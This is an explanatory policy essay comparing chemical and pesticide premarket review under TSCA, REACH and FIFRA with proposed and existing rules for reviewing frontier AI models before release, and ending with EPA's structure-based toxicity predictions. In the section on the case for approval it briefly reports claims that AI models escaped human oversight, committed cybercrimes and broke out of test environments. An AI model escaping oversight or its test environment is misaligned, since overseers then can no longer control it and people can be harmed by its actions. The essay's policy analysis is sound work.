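# Chemical and pesticide review as a model for reviewing frontier AI before deployment

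## What premarket review is, and why chemicals are compared with AI

Premarket review is any government check of a product before a firm may sell or release it. Governments review medicines, aircraft, pesticides and many industrial chemicals this way, but mostly not AI models. As of 4 December 2026, no US federal law required a risk evaluation before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants such a law. Several bills in Congress would change that. Anyone drafting one can draw on decades of experience from other industries, though some of it is discouraging.

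Under a *notification* rule, a firm tells the regulator what it plans to do and may go ahead unless the regulator objects. REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, has a rule of this kind in its exemption for research. Under Article 9 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), a company that makes or imports a substance purely for research and development tells the European Chemicals Agency who it is, what the substance is, how much it expects to make and which customers will handle it. The company may start two weeks later if the agency has not told it otherwise.

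Under an *approval* rule, also called "licensing", nobody may sell the product until the regulator explicitly says yes. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, define approval regulation somewhat more narrowly, as a system in which the regulator also makes the firm run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue. On their account, the two powers reinforce each other, because the veto gives firms a reason to test properly and the tests give the regulator evidence for its decision.

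A bill that required AI companies to "register" their models could mean any of three things. The lightest is filing information with the government without needing a licence. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes this for AI, with developers submitting a model's size, evaluation results and similar facts to a government database before public deployment. Registration under REACH is stricter. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", a firm may not make or sell a substance until it has filed the prescribed data. Under FIFRA, the US pesticide law, registration means approval, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant before anyone may sell the product.

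### Hazard, exposure and risk

In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a widely used drug for strep infections. The company's control laboratory checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. The company shipped 633 crates, mainly as a treatment for children with strep throat. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models that opens with this case, doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths a month later. A laboratory of the American Medical Association then ran the first toxicity test and found diethylene glycol, a compound used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what remained, but more than 100 people died.

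The *hazard* of diethylene glycol, meaning the harm it can do, is the same in antifreeze as in medicine, since it can kill a person who swallows enough of it. The *exposure* differed because antifreeze sits in a closed cooling system and people who handle it do not normally drink it, while the elixir was given to sick children by the spoonful. *Risk*, the chance and size of the resulting harm, depends on both hazard and exposure, so it was small with antifreeze and very high with the elixir.

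So a regulator can ban a compound, or allow it but keep it out of medicines. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the US law on industrial chemicals, allows the second approach. Section 5 of the act, as it appears in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets the EPA require a new notice when a company puts a known chemical to a significant new use. To decide whether a new use is significant, the agency must consider how much it changes the type, size and duration of people's exposure. For an AI model, the rough equivalents of hazard and exposure are what the model can do and who can get it to do so. A model that could help someone make a pathogen poses a very different risk if it stays inside a single laboratory than if anyone can download it.

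### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a good one. Both errors do harm, but one is usually easier to see, and people blame the regulator for that one.

With medicines, the harm from allowing a bad drug is usually easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. Doctors noticed when Elixir Sulfanilamide killed their patients, and the next year Congress passed the drug-safety legislation it had been considering. The 1962 law followed thalidomide, which caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug. A patient who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year sooner is much harder to identify, and may never have known that the drug was under review.

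Industrial chemicals tend to reverse this. If a solvent slightly raises the rate of some cancer twenty years later, among people who have been exposed to hundreds of other substances in the meantime, no doctor is going to notice. But the company waiting for permission knows exactly how many days late the answer is and roughly what the delay has cost. A chemicals regulator therefore probably hears far more about its delays than about its mistaken clearances.

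It is unclear which pattern AI would follow. If a regulator held back a model, its developer and would-be customers would notice at once, while the victim of a fraud or a cyberattack might never find out that a model was involved. In that respect AI resembles chemicals. A real catastrophe would be as visible as the elixir disaster, but there may be no smaller disasters first from which people could learn where to look. That could lead people to assume that the worst harm on record is the worst possible, a mistake Carpenter and Ezell call the "Lucretius problem", a term they borrow.

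### What a frontier model is, and how it reaches the public

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Carpenter and Ezell list four traits these models usually have: general usefulness, costly research and development, abilities that lend themselves to misuse, and risks to whole systems as well as to individual users. None of these traits is a precise legal test. In July 2026, the US government was reportedly close to a final voluntary framework for reviewing such models before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the meaning of "frontier model" among the open questions.

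A developer makes a model by *training* it. Computers work through an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior. *Training compute* is the total count of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 10^12 weights, trained on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, would then need

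6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

Legislators like this number because the developer can estimate it before training starts, and because a very large run needs a very large datacenter, which is hard to hide. It also leaves small firms alone. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes frontier rules in general as targeting natural bottlenecks such as compute, and large, well-resourced companies, to keep the burden narrow. Training costs make this plausible. According to *Certified Safe*, the largest training investment in 2017 was about $600,000, and by 2024 the most capable models cost over $100 million. However, compute measures the effort put into training, which is not always a good indicator of hazard and does not indicate exposure at all.

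After the main run the developer usually trains the model further, to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and runs *capability evaluations*, which test what it can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. At some point in this process the company's own staff start using the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. To release the model, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. Publishing them makes it an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run and which nobody can recall. The point at which a model reaches the market is therefore much less definite than it is for a bottle of syrup.

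### Why most proposals looked to medicines and aircraft

People who wanted governments to license such models looked first to the FDA. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like regime for AI at a congressional hearing in 2023, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA for principles for overseeing the most capable models. The comparison was still in use in October 2026, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, was asking for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). The other main example of a regulator with a real veto came from aviation, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) added nuclear reactors. Some comparisons come from outside the safety agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) discusses a body modeled on FINRA, the industry-run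 organization that polices American stockbrokers.

*Certified Safe* presents the fullest aircraft-based plan, which adapts the process the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify a new type of plane. Any model whose planned training compute exceeded a large threshold would enter the process before training began. The regulator would first authorize the training run, after reviewing the timeline, expected capabilities and security measures. During the run, the regulator and developer would together write the requirements for legal deployment and an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and if the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of release. The plan depends on frontier models being few and following a fairly standard path of development, as they did in 2024.

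Carpenter and Ezell, writing in the same year, examined the conditions that had made drug approval possible and doubted that AI met them. A drug regulator reviews a molecule, which is easy to identify. It knows which firms make drugs and can see that they are running trials. The trials look for harms that doctors already understand, such as liver damage, in samples large enough for ordinary statistics. Frontier AI does not fit this approach well. Other companies can modify a model and change its risks, the worst harms have never happened, and a regulator may have no power over a developer in another country. Even for drugs, oversight after approval is incomplete. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later.

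The two papers disagree less than they seem to. *Certified Safe* itself lists among its main obstacles the lack of reliable experiments and of a complete set of requirements for them to test. It recommends filling these gaps before approval begins. Carpenter and Ezell treat them as preconditions that may take a long time to develop, as they did for drugs. In 1906 the US government could only inspect medicines and remove them once they were on sale. It gained the power to block them before sale in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell concede that slow learning works poorly if the first severe failure is irreversible.

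### What chemicals add

Chemical regulators work under harder conditions than drug reviewers. A drug company gives the FDA extensive data from years of trials. The EPA may receive very little data on a new industrial chemical, because TSCA generally requires the company to submit only what it has, knows or can reasonably find out. There are also far more chemicals than drugs. Companies claim confidentiality for much of what they file, and the EPA's public notice of a new filing normally names only the general class of the substance. And when Congress passed TSCA in 1976, tens of thousands of chemicals were already in use, so the EPA had to decide which to test first.

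This is closer to the situation anyone reviewing AI models would face today. Modified versions of models are multiplying, evaluations are immature, developers guard their methods, and many capable models have already been released, some with open weights. The comparison with medicine helps little with these problems because it draws on a review system that had largely solved them.

Few people have pursued the comparison. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020) drew it early, as a thought experiment that it describes as not well researched. McKernon and colleagues cite REACH as one of several precedents for a model registry. Stix and colleagues make the most deliberate case. They reviewed seven industries and gave most attention to new chemicals, new pesticides and dangerous biological agents. They judged accidents in these fields to be most like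 the AI accidents they feared, which would be wide in reach, fast and hard to put right, but they did not measure the resemblance. They also wanted fields where regulators already control use before sale, which narrowed the choice. The resemblance is a good reason to study chemical review but does not yet justify copying it. Chemicals also share a limitation with medicines as a guide, because a molecule stays the same after sale and an AI model may change.

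### Five questions for any regime

Premarket regimes differ in what triggers review, who must supply which data, who bears the burden of proof, what happens if the regulator does not act by its deadline, and what standard the product must meet.

Review can be triggered by newness, as under TSCA, which requires a company to notify the EPA if it wants to make a chemical not yet on the agency's list. It can also be triggered by quantity. Under REACH, each manufacturer or importer must register a substance once it makes or imports at least one tonne a year. *Certified Safe* uses compute as the trigger. Any such size threshold will miss some dangerous chemicals or models that fall below it and include some harmless ones above it.

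REACH requires registrants to provide a minimum set of data, which grows at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Drug companies must run new experiments on people. The TSCA notice mostly contains data that already exist.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is for new products. A product whose risks are unknown stays off the market if the firm must show that it is safe, but can be sold if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, which gives the firm a reason not to look for risks. AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do* singles out the drug rules for making the manufacturer show safety. TSCA now falls between the two approaches. When the EPA finds the information insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order that limits or forbids the chemical, and the company may proceed only on the order's terms.

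Then there is the *default rule*. The drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug, and if the agency did nothing the drug could go on sale. Under TSCA the EPA has 90 days, which it can extend by up to 90 more. If it misses the deadline it generally refunds the fee, but it must still decide, and the company must still wait. (These rules may not last. The Senate had an overhaul of TSCA before it in August 2026, and more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates were urging it not to weaken the act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).)

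The last point of comparison is the standard a product must meet. The EPA judges whether a new chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, and it must leave costs out of that judgment. A drug must be both safe and effective. Frontier models have no settled standard, and Carpenter and Ezell count the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk among the greatest obstacles to approval. Two laws can both use the word "registration" and still differ on all five points, so a rule for solvents is best compared with a rule for language models one point at a time.

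## What AI proposals would require before release

Even without a law requiring review, the US government held back an AI model in the summer of 2026. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described this sequence of events and concluded that it had formalized a practice of government approval.

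OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But few companies would lightly refuse a government that can make trouble for them elsewhere, and a company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal. LawAI, a legal research group, objects to the government's use of legal powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to replace them with legislation. Meanwhile, by early December, a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

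The proposals in Congress and the laws already in force differ mainly in what the government has to do before a release becomes illegal. Under the June order, the government can only make requests. Under some bills, it would have to find a serious danger and issue an order. Under the strictest, a release would be illegal until the government approved it.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

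### Duties already in force

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier AI laws. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They mostly require developers to document and disclose information.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bills. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. But the notice does not start a period in which the Commission can object, so a developer that has met its duties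 may release the model without waiting for a response.

The Commission's power comes after release. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, those measures can include restricting a model or recalling it from the market, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, much as it does for contaminated food, but it would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already copied.

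Martino Lena is more worried about what the Office can learn. Developers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that these were their own choices. An official could therefore have every document in the file and still not know why the testing stopped when it did. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such decisions visible without dictating them. Hungary has proposed a more direct approach, putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

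### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed American bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as the central part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. They and four colleagues introduced that part separately on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called it a visibility bill with a "big stick" attached, which is roughly accurate.

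The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with enough revenue and AI spending to publish a framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks and decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would also have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. The report would be due "before or when" the model comes out, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, so a company could release the report and the model at the same time. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

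The enforcement tool is the Secretary's emergency order, which can suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. A provisional order followed immediately by a final one would last 135 days in total.

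The developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day.

These orders would be hard to use against a model that was only suspected of being dangerous. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. For an emergency order, the risk must also be "present or impending". The July bill would require the Secretary to make a finding of danger, whereas under TSCA a lack of information is itself a reason to restrict a new chemical. If a developer had run few tests, the Secretary would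 have little evidence to support that finding.

The emergency section would also limit the government, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under that section. This addresses much of LawAI's complaint about borrowed legal powers, though it might not stop an official from informally asking a developer to restrict a model.

The July version of the bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, keeps the outside verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models. It still contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican on the July bill, is not formally on the new one, although Trahan says they are still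 talking.

Several narrower or less finished proposals would also let the government stop models. One bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

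### S.5616, the closest match to a chemical notice

The proposal closest to chemical notification is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. Four of the five had already published an outline, which the Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described as the first congressional framework devoted entirely to extreme risks from advanced AI.

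S.5616 would have applied to models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or hacking. A new office in the Department of Commerce would have had a year to design an evaluation for these models. Anyone who wanted to deploy one would have had to run the evaluation and send the office the results with a written notice.

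On receiving the notice, the office "may initiate a review". If it did, it had 90 days from accepting the notice to score the results against a standard rubric and decide whether the developer had done enough to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. If the remaining risk to national security was too great, the office could prohibit deployment, but it had to explain why. The developer could then ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days allowed for either. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison.

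The evaluation would have measured a model's danger against a *baseline*, meaning a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a covered frontier model. Suppose a hobbyist with a search engine and a small, older model could already get halfway to working malware. The evaluation would count only the help the new model gave beyond that. But other frontier models do not count toward the baseline, so if nine of them already offered the same help, the evaluation would still treat the tenth as raising the risk. This rule is a sensible way to keep companies from weakening the standard by citing one another's models, but it also means that a prohibition might sometimes keep a model off the market without making anyone safer.

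Section 8(d) requires a person who wants to deploy a covered model to carry out the evaluation and send the notice with the findings, but it does not require that person to wait before deploying. Section 9 forbids deployment only of a model that the office has already prohibited. If the office had not opened a review, a developer could therefore have released a model, including by publishing its weights, the day after giving notice. The bill also contains no express ban on releasing a model while a review is under way.

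S.5616 and TSCA both give the government 90 days, but S.5616 as written would not have made the AI developer wait at all. On this point it was weaker than TSCA, and weaker even than the drug law of 1938, which imposed a 60-day wait. Section 8(e) of the bill might have closed this gap, since it let the Secretary set timelines by regulation for the duties in section 8, but it is arguable whether that power would cover a compulsory waiting period.

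### Bills that would make the developer wait

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation program for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model, but the bill would not require them to pass. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* compares the bill with a milder proposal from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release.

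The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy is a Republican, which makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three main ones now before Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Secretary of Commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the government could limit how fast a company's models grew more capable.

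Hashim and colleagues call this the strongest of the three bills, and on most points it is. Its weakness is that although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, most of the other measures would not start until 18 months after the bill passed. The paper also describes the Secretary's power as a power to block a release, so a model that met the standards could presumably be released if the Secretary did nothing.

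Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December 2026, according to a notice from Targeted News Service. Of the three bills, only this one would require approval in the strict sense. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would leave the testing to independent organizations. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect write the Trump administration's present practice into law. If so, it might change less for a company like OpenAI than the word "approval" suggests, because OpenAI already waits.

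### The case for approval

Supporters of approval usually begin by pointing to other products. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States has long checked things that can affect many people's health and safety, and that it should do the same for frontier AI. He concedes that AI catastrophes are still theoretical but says the capabilities that could cause them already exist, especially in hacking.

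Recent incidents have strengthened this argument. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to Senate leaders about models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation before companies deploy a model internally or externally. Jacobs also complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites the precedent of social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

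None of this quite justifies requiring approval before release. Someone could accept all of it and still prefer FRONTIER's emergency orders, which don't affect harmless models. But those orders require evidence of danger, and the company that wants to release the model holds most of that evidence. Requiring approval would put the burden of proof on the company, which would give it a reason to test properly. Carpenter and Ezell saw the same incentive in a regulator's veto.

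The other main reason for review before release is that nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. This argument is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can switch off in an afternoon. But a few days of access may be enough for someone to break into a hospital's network, and switching off the model will not recover the data.

Approval could also be fairer to companies than the present arrangement. A licensing statute can set a deadline, require the regulator to give reasons and let the developer appeal. OpenAI, by contrast, had a request, a delay and eventually permission to proceed. Someone who thinks the government will intervene anyway has good reason to want it to follow rules.

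### The case against approval

Opponents worry first about delay. In *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, complained that a developer would have to get past a series of "bureaucratic barricades" and then face further rules that made the model hard to sell. It argued that this would hold back development in the state where much of the leading work happens. The Trump administration had a similar view of regulation in general. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes federal policy through early 2026 as treating burdensome rules as obstacles in a race with China.

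Delaying release for review may do more harm for AI than for chemicals. A useful solvent can sell for decades, so a three-month review uses up little of that time. If an AI model stays competitive for six months, a 90-day review uses up half its commercial life. The delay also hurts customers, including those who would have used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Supporters can reply that a deadline limits the damage, and that a developer can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. But a deadline helps only if something happens when it passes. Under strict approval, the developer still can't release the model if an overworked office misses the date. If models are instead approved by default once the deadline passes, the same office will let through models that nobody has examined.

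Requiring approval could also protect the largest AI companies from competition. Preparing a file for a regulator costs roughly the same whether a company has ten billion dollars or ten million, and a large company can sell its older models while it waits. Schiff was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but they may have wanted it partly because it would protect them.

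The usual answer is to exempt small companies, and most of these bills try to. FRONTIER requires outside verification only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. S.5616 stated that new rules should not bar new entrants, but its compute threshold made no allowance for a young company with one very large model. Some evidence also suggests that leading companies would choose lighter rules if they could write them. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER, arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than existing law does, and could head off stronger rules later. That looks like self-interest, but such a bill would also leave the government with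 less power over newcomers.

The best-supported objection is that the regulator is not ready. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) listed what did not yet exist, including evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. It expected these to take years to build. An office that had to approve models before then would be guessing, presumably in whichever direction drew less criticism. S.5616 authorized $50 million for its new office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, a small staff for checking the work of some of the richest companies in the world.

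A government could require notification first and add approval once the tests are good enough. The regulator would at least see real models while it learned. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress overrides state laws immediately and the federal substitute takes years to build, nobody will be enforcing any rules in between. The revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE and MONITOR avoid this gap by leaving stronger state laws in place.

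Some critics of pre-release review would rather focus on *resilience*, which means making society better at withstanding misuse from any source. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). On their view, the best place to stop an AI-written phishing message is the recipient's email system, because some model will always write it. They also argue that licensing concentrates AI in a few hands, which creates single points of failure. The case for resilience is strong where defenses are cheap and quick to install, but weaker for a new pathogen, since vaccines take time and not everyone gets one. The two approaches can also work together. A hold of a few weeks before release is more useful if the people who maintain hospitals and power grids can use the model during that time.

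Better-drafted rules could reduce delay and the protection of incumbents, but they cannot make up for tests that do not yet exist. For now, the lack of tests favors a compulsory notice with a real waiting period over full approval, at least for models the developer can still switch off. The case for approval is considerably stronger for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the weights after a mistaken release.

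### The instruments side by side

| Instrument and status, 4 December 2026 | Trigger | Before release | Clock, and effect of silence | Standard and power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House order, June 2026 (in force) | New frontier models | Voluntary federal review | Release stays lawful | The government can ask a developer to hold back |
| EU AI Act (law) | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notify within two weeks, evaluate, reduce risks | No wait for an answer | Commission can restrict or recall a model over systemic risk |
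| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report; larger developers also publish a framework | No wait; emergency orders expire after 45 and 90 days | Secretary can suspend a model over imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | Advanced models | Independent verification | Release presumably proceeds | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal standards |
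| S.5616, 2024 (lapsed) | More than 10^26 operations | Run the official evaluation and give notice | 90 days if the office opens a review; silence permits release | Office can prohibit a model over weapons or cyber risk |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models, including internal use | Government testing | Most duties start after 18 months; release presumably proceeds if the model meets the standards | Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
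| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Independent testing and government approval | Silence means no release | Government can withhold approval |

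## New chemicals in the United States: notice before 2016, a required finding since

S.5616 would have let an AI developer go ahead if the government did not respond, while the MONITOR Act would make it wait for an answer. The United States has used both rules for industrial chemicals. For most of TSCA's history, a company could start making a new chemical once 90 days had passed without an objection from the EPA. Since 22 June 2016, it has had to wait for a written finding about the chemical's risk, called an *affirmative determination*. Comparing the two periods gives a fair idea of each rule's drawbacks, although presidents, budgets and the number of filings changed too.

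### Ninety days and no required tests

The company's filing is called a *premanufacture notice*. EPA's *Legislative and Regulatory Authority for Reviewing New Chemicals under TSCA* lists what the agency can require in it, including the chemical's identity, production volume, uses, releases and human exposure. The last item is "existing available test data", so a company that had never tested its chemical could legally file without any test results.

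The EPA estimated that most notices for new chemicals contained no test data of any type, and that only about 15% contained data on health or safety, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some took more than a year. A company also had to hand over any results it had, so a voluntary test could either help or hurt it.

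Under the old law, the EPA issued risk determinations for about 20% of submissions, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It "dropped" the other 80% from review, and companies could then sell those chemicals. The agency's scientists did screen them and, as GAO reported, dropped a chemical when they predicted low toxicity or expected little exposure. But the law did not require them to record a finding, so a chemical that looked harmless and one that the agency lacked the evidence to stop could both reach the market without one.

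To issue a rule requiring tests, the EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies would make a lot of it and expose many people or much of the environment. An order restricting a new chemical needed similar findings. Since evidence of risk comes mostly from tests, the less a company knew about its chemical, the harder it was for the EPA to require testing. The emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act have the same weakness.

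### Guessing toxicity from structure

Without test data, the EPA reasoned by analogy, a method three of its scientists described as suited to "the presence of limited data" (Auer, Nabholz and Baetcke, 1990, *Mode of action and the assessment of chemical hazards*). A team of specialists looked for already-tested chemicals with a similar molecular structure. They estimated basic properties, such as whether the new chemical would dissolve more readily in fat or in water, partly by adding up known values for fragments of the molecule. They used these properties to estimate how much of it would pass through the skin, lungs or gut. The team then considered what the body would turn the chemical into and whether any part of it was likely to react with DNA. They rated their concern about each kind of harm from low to high, and chemicals that worried them went on to a fuller assessment.

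Europe already required a basic set of tests for new chemicals sold in quantities above one tonne a year, so regulators could check the American predictions. In the *Joint Project on the Evaluation of (Quantitative) Structure Activity Relationships* (EPA, 1994), the EPA predicted the properties of 144 chemicals that companies had tested for the European authorities, and the EPA and the European Commission compared the predictions with the test results.

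The team predicted some properties well. Its biodegradation predictions agreed with the tests 93% of the time. Its toxicity estimates were within a factor of ten for 82% of the chemicals tested on fish and 71% of those tested on daphnia, a kind of water flea. Its ratings for repeated-dose toxicity, the harm from exposure day after day, matched the tests for only 57% of chemicals.

The averages make the predictions look better than they were, because most of the chemicals were harmless in most respects. The predictions were much worse for the chemicals that European authorities had classified as dangerous.

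| Effect | All chemicals: prediction matched test | Chemicals classified as dangerous: prediction missed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning from a single swallowed dose | 85% | 18 of 21 |
| Skin irritation | 82% | 8 of 18 |
| Skin allergy | 84% | 19 of 28 |
| Repeated-dose toxicity | 57% | 6 of 8 |

(For repeated-dose toxicity, a miss means a rating at least one full level too low.) Calling all 140 chemicals in the skin allergy comparison harmless, without looking at them, would have been right 80% of the time, only four percentage points below the EPA's experts, but it would have missed every allergen.

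The comparison put the EPA at a disadvantage in some ways. Its team did not normally predict irritation or allergy and put little emphasis on single-dose poisoning, and the sample contained more drugs and pesticides than it usually saw. But repeated-dose toxicity was central to its work. The EPA pointed out that most of its underestimates of it were small. In 23 of 41, it had rated the toxicity "low" where the test supported "low-moderate". It still concluded that it should consider requiring a repeated-dose test whenever it expected moderate or higher exposure.

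When a prediction and a test disagreed, it was sometimes unclear which was wrong. The EPA's predictions of mutagenicity, the ability to damage genes, matched the test results for 87% of the chemicals. The EPA raised this figure to 94%, mainly by treating 12 of the 21 disagreements as probable test errors, because the tests were known to work poorly on those classes of chemical. The EPA may have been right, but only further testing could have confirmed it.

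The predictions also covered harms that the European tests did not look for. The EPA team expected 46 of the chemicals to harm development before or after birth, 33 to cause cancer and 21 to damage the nervous system. The European side called this "a considerable source of disquiet". It still kept its tests because, according to the European conclusions in EPA (1993), its 12 national authorities, soon to be 16, could not all reproduce the judgment of one group of experts who had worked together for years.

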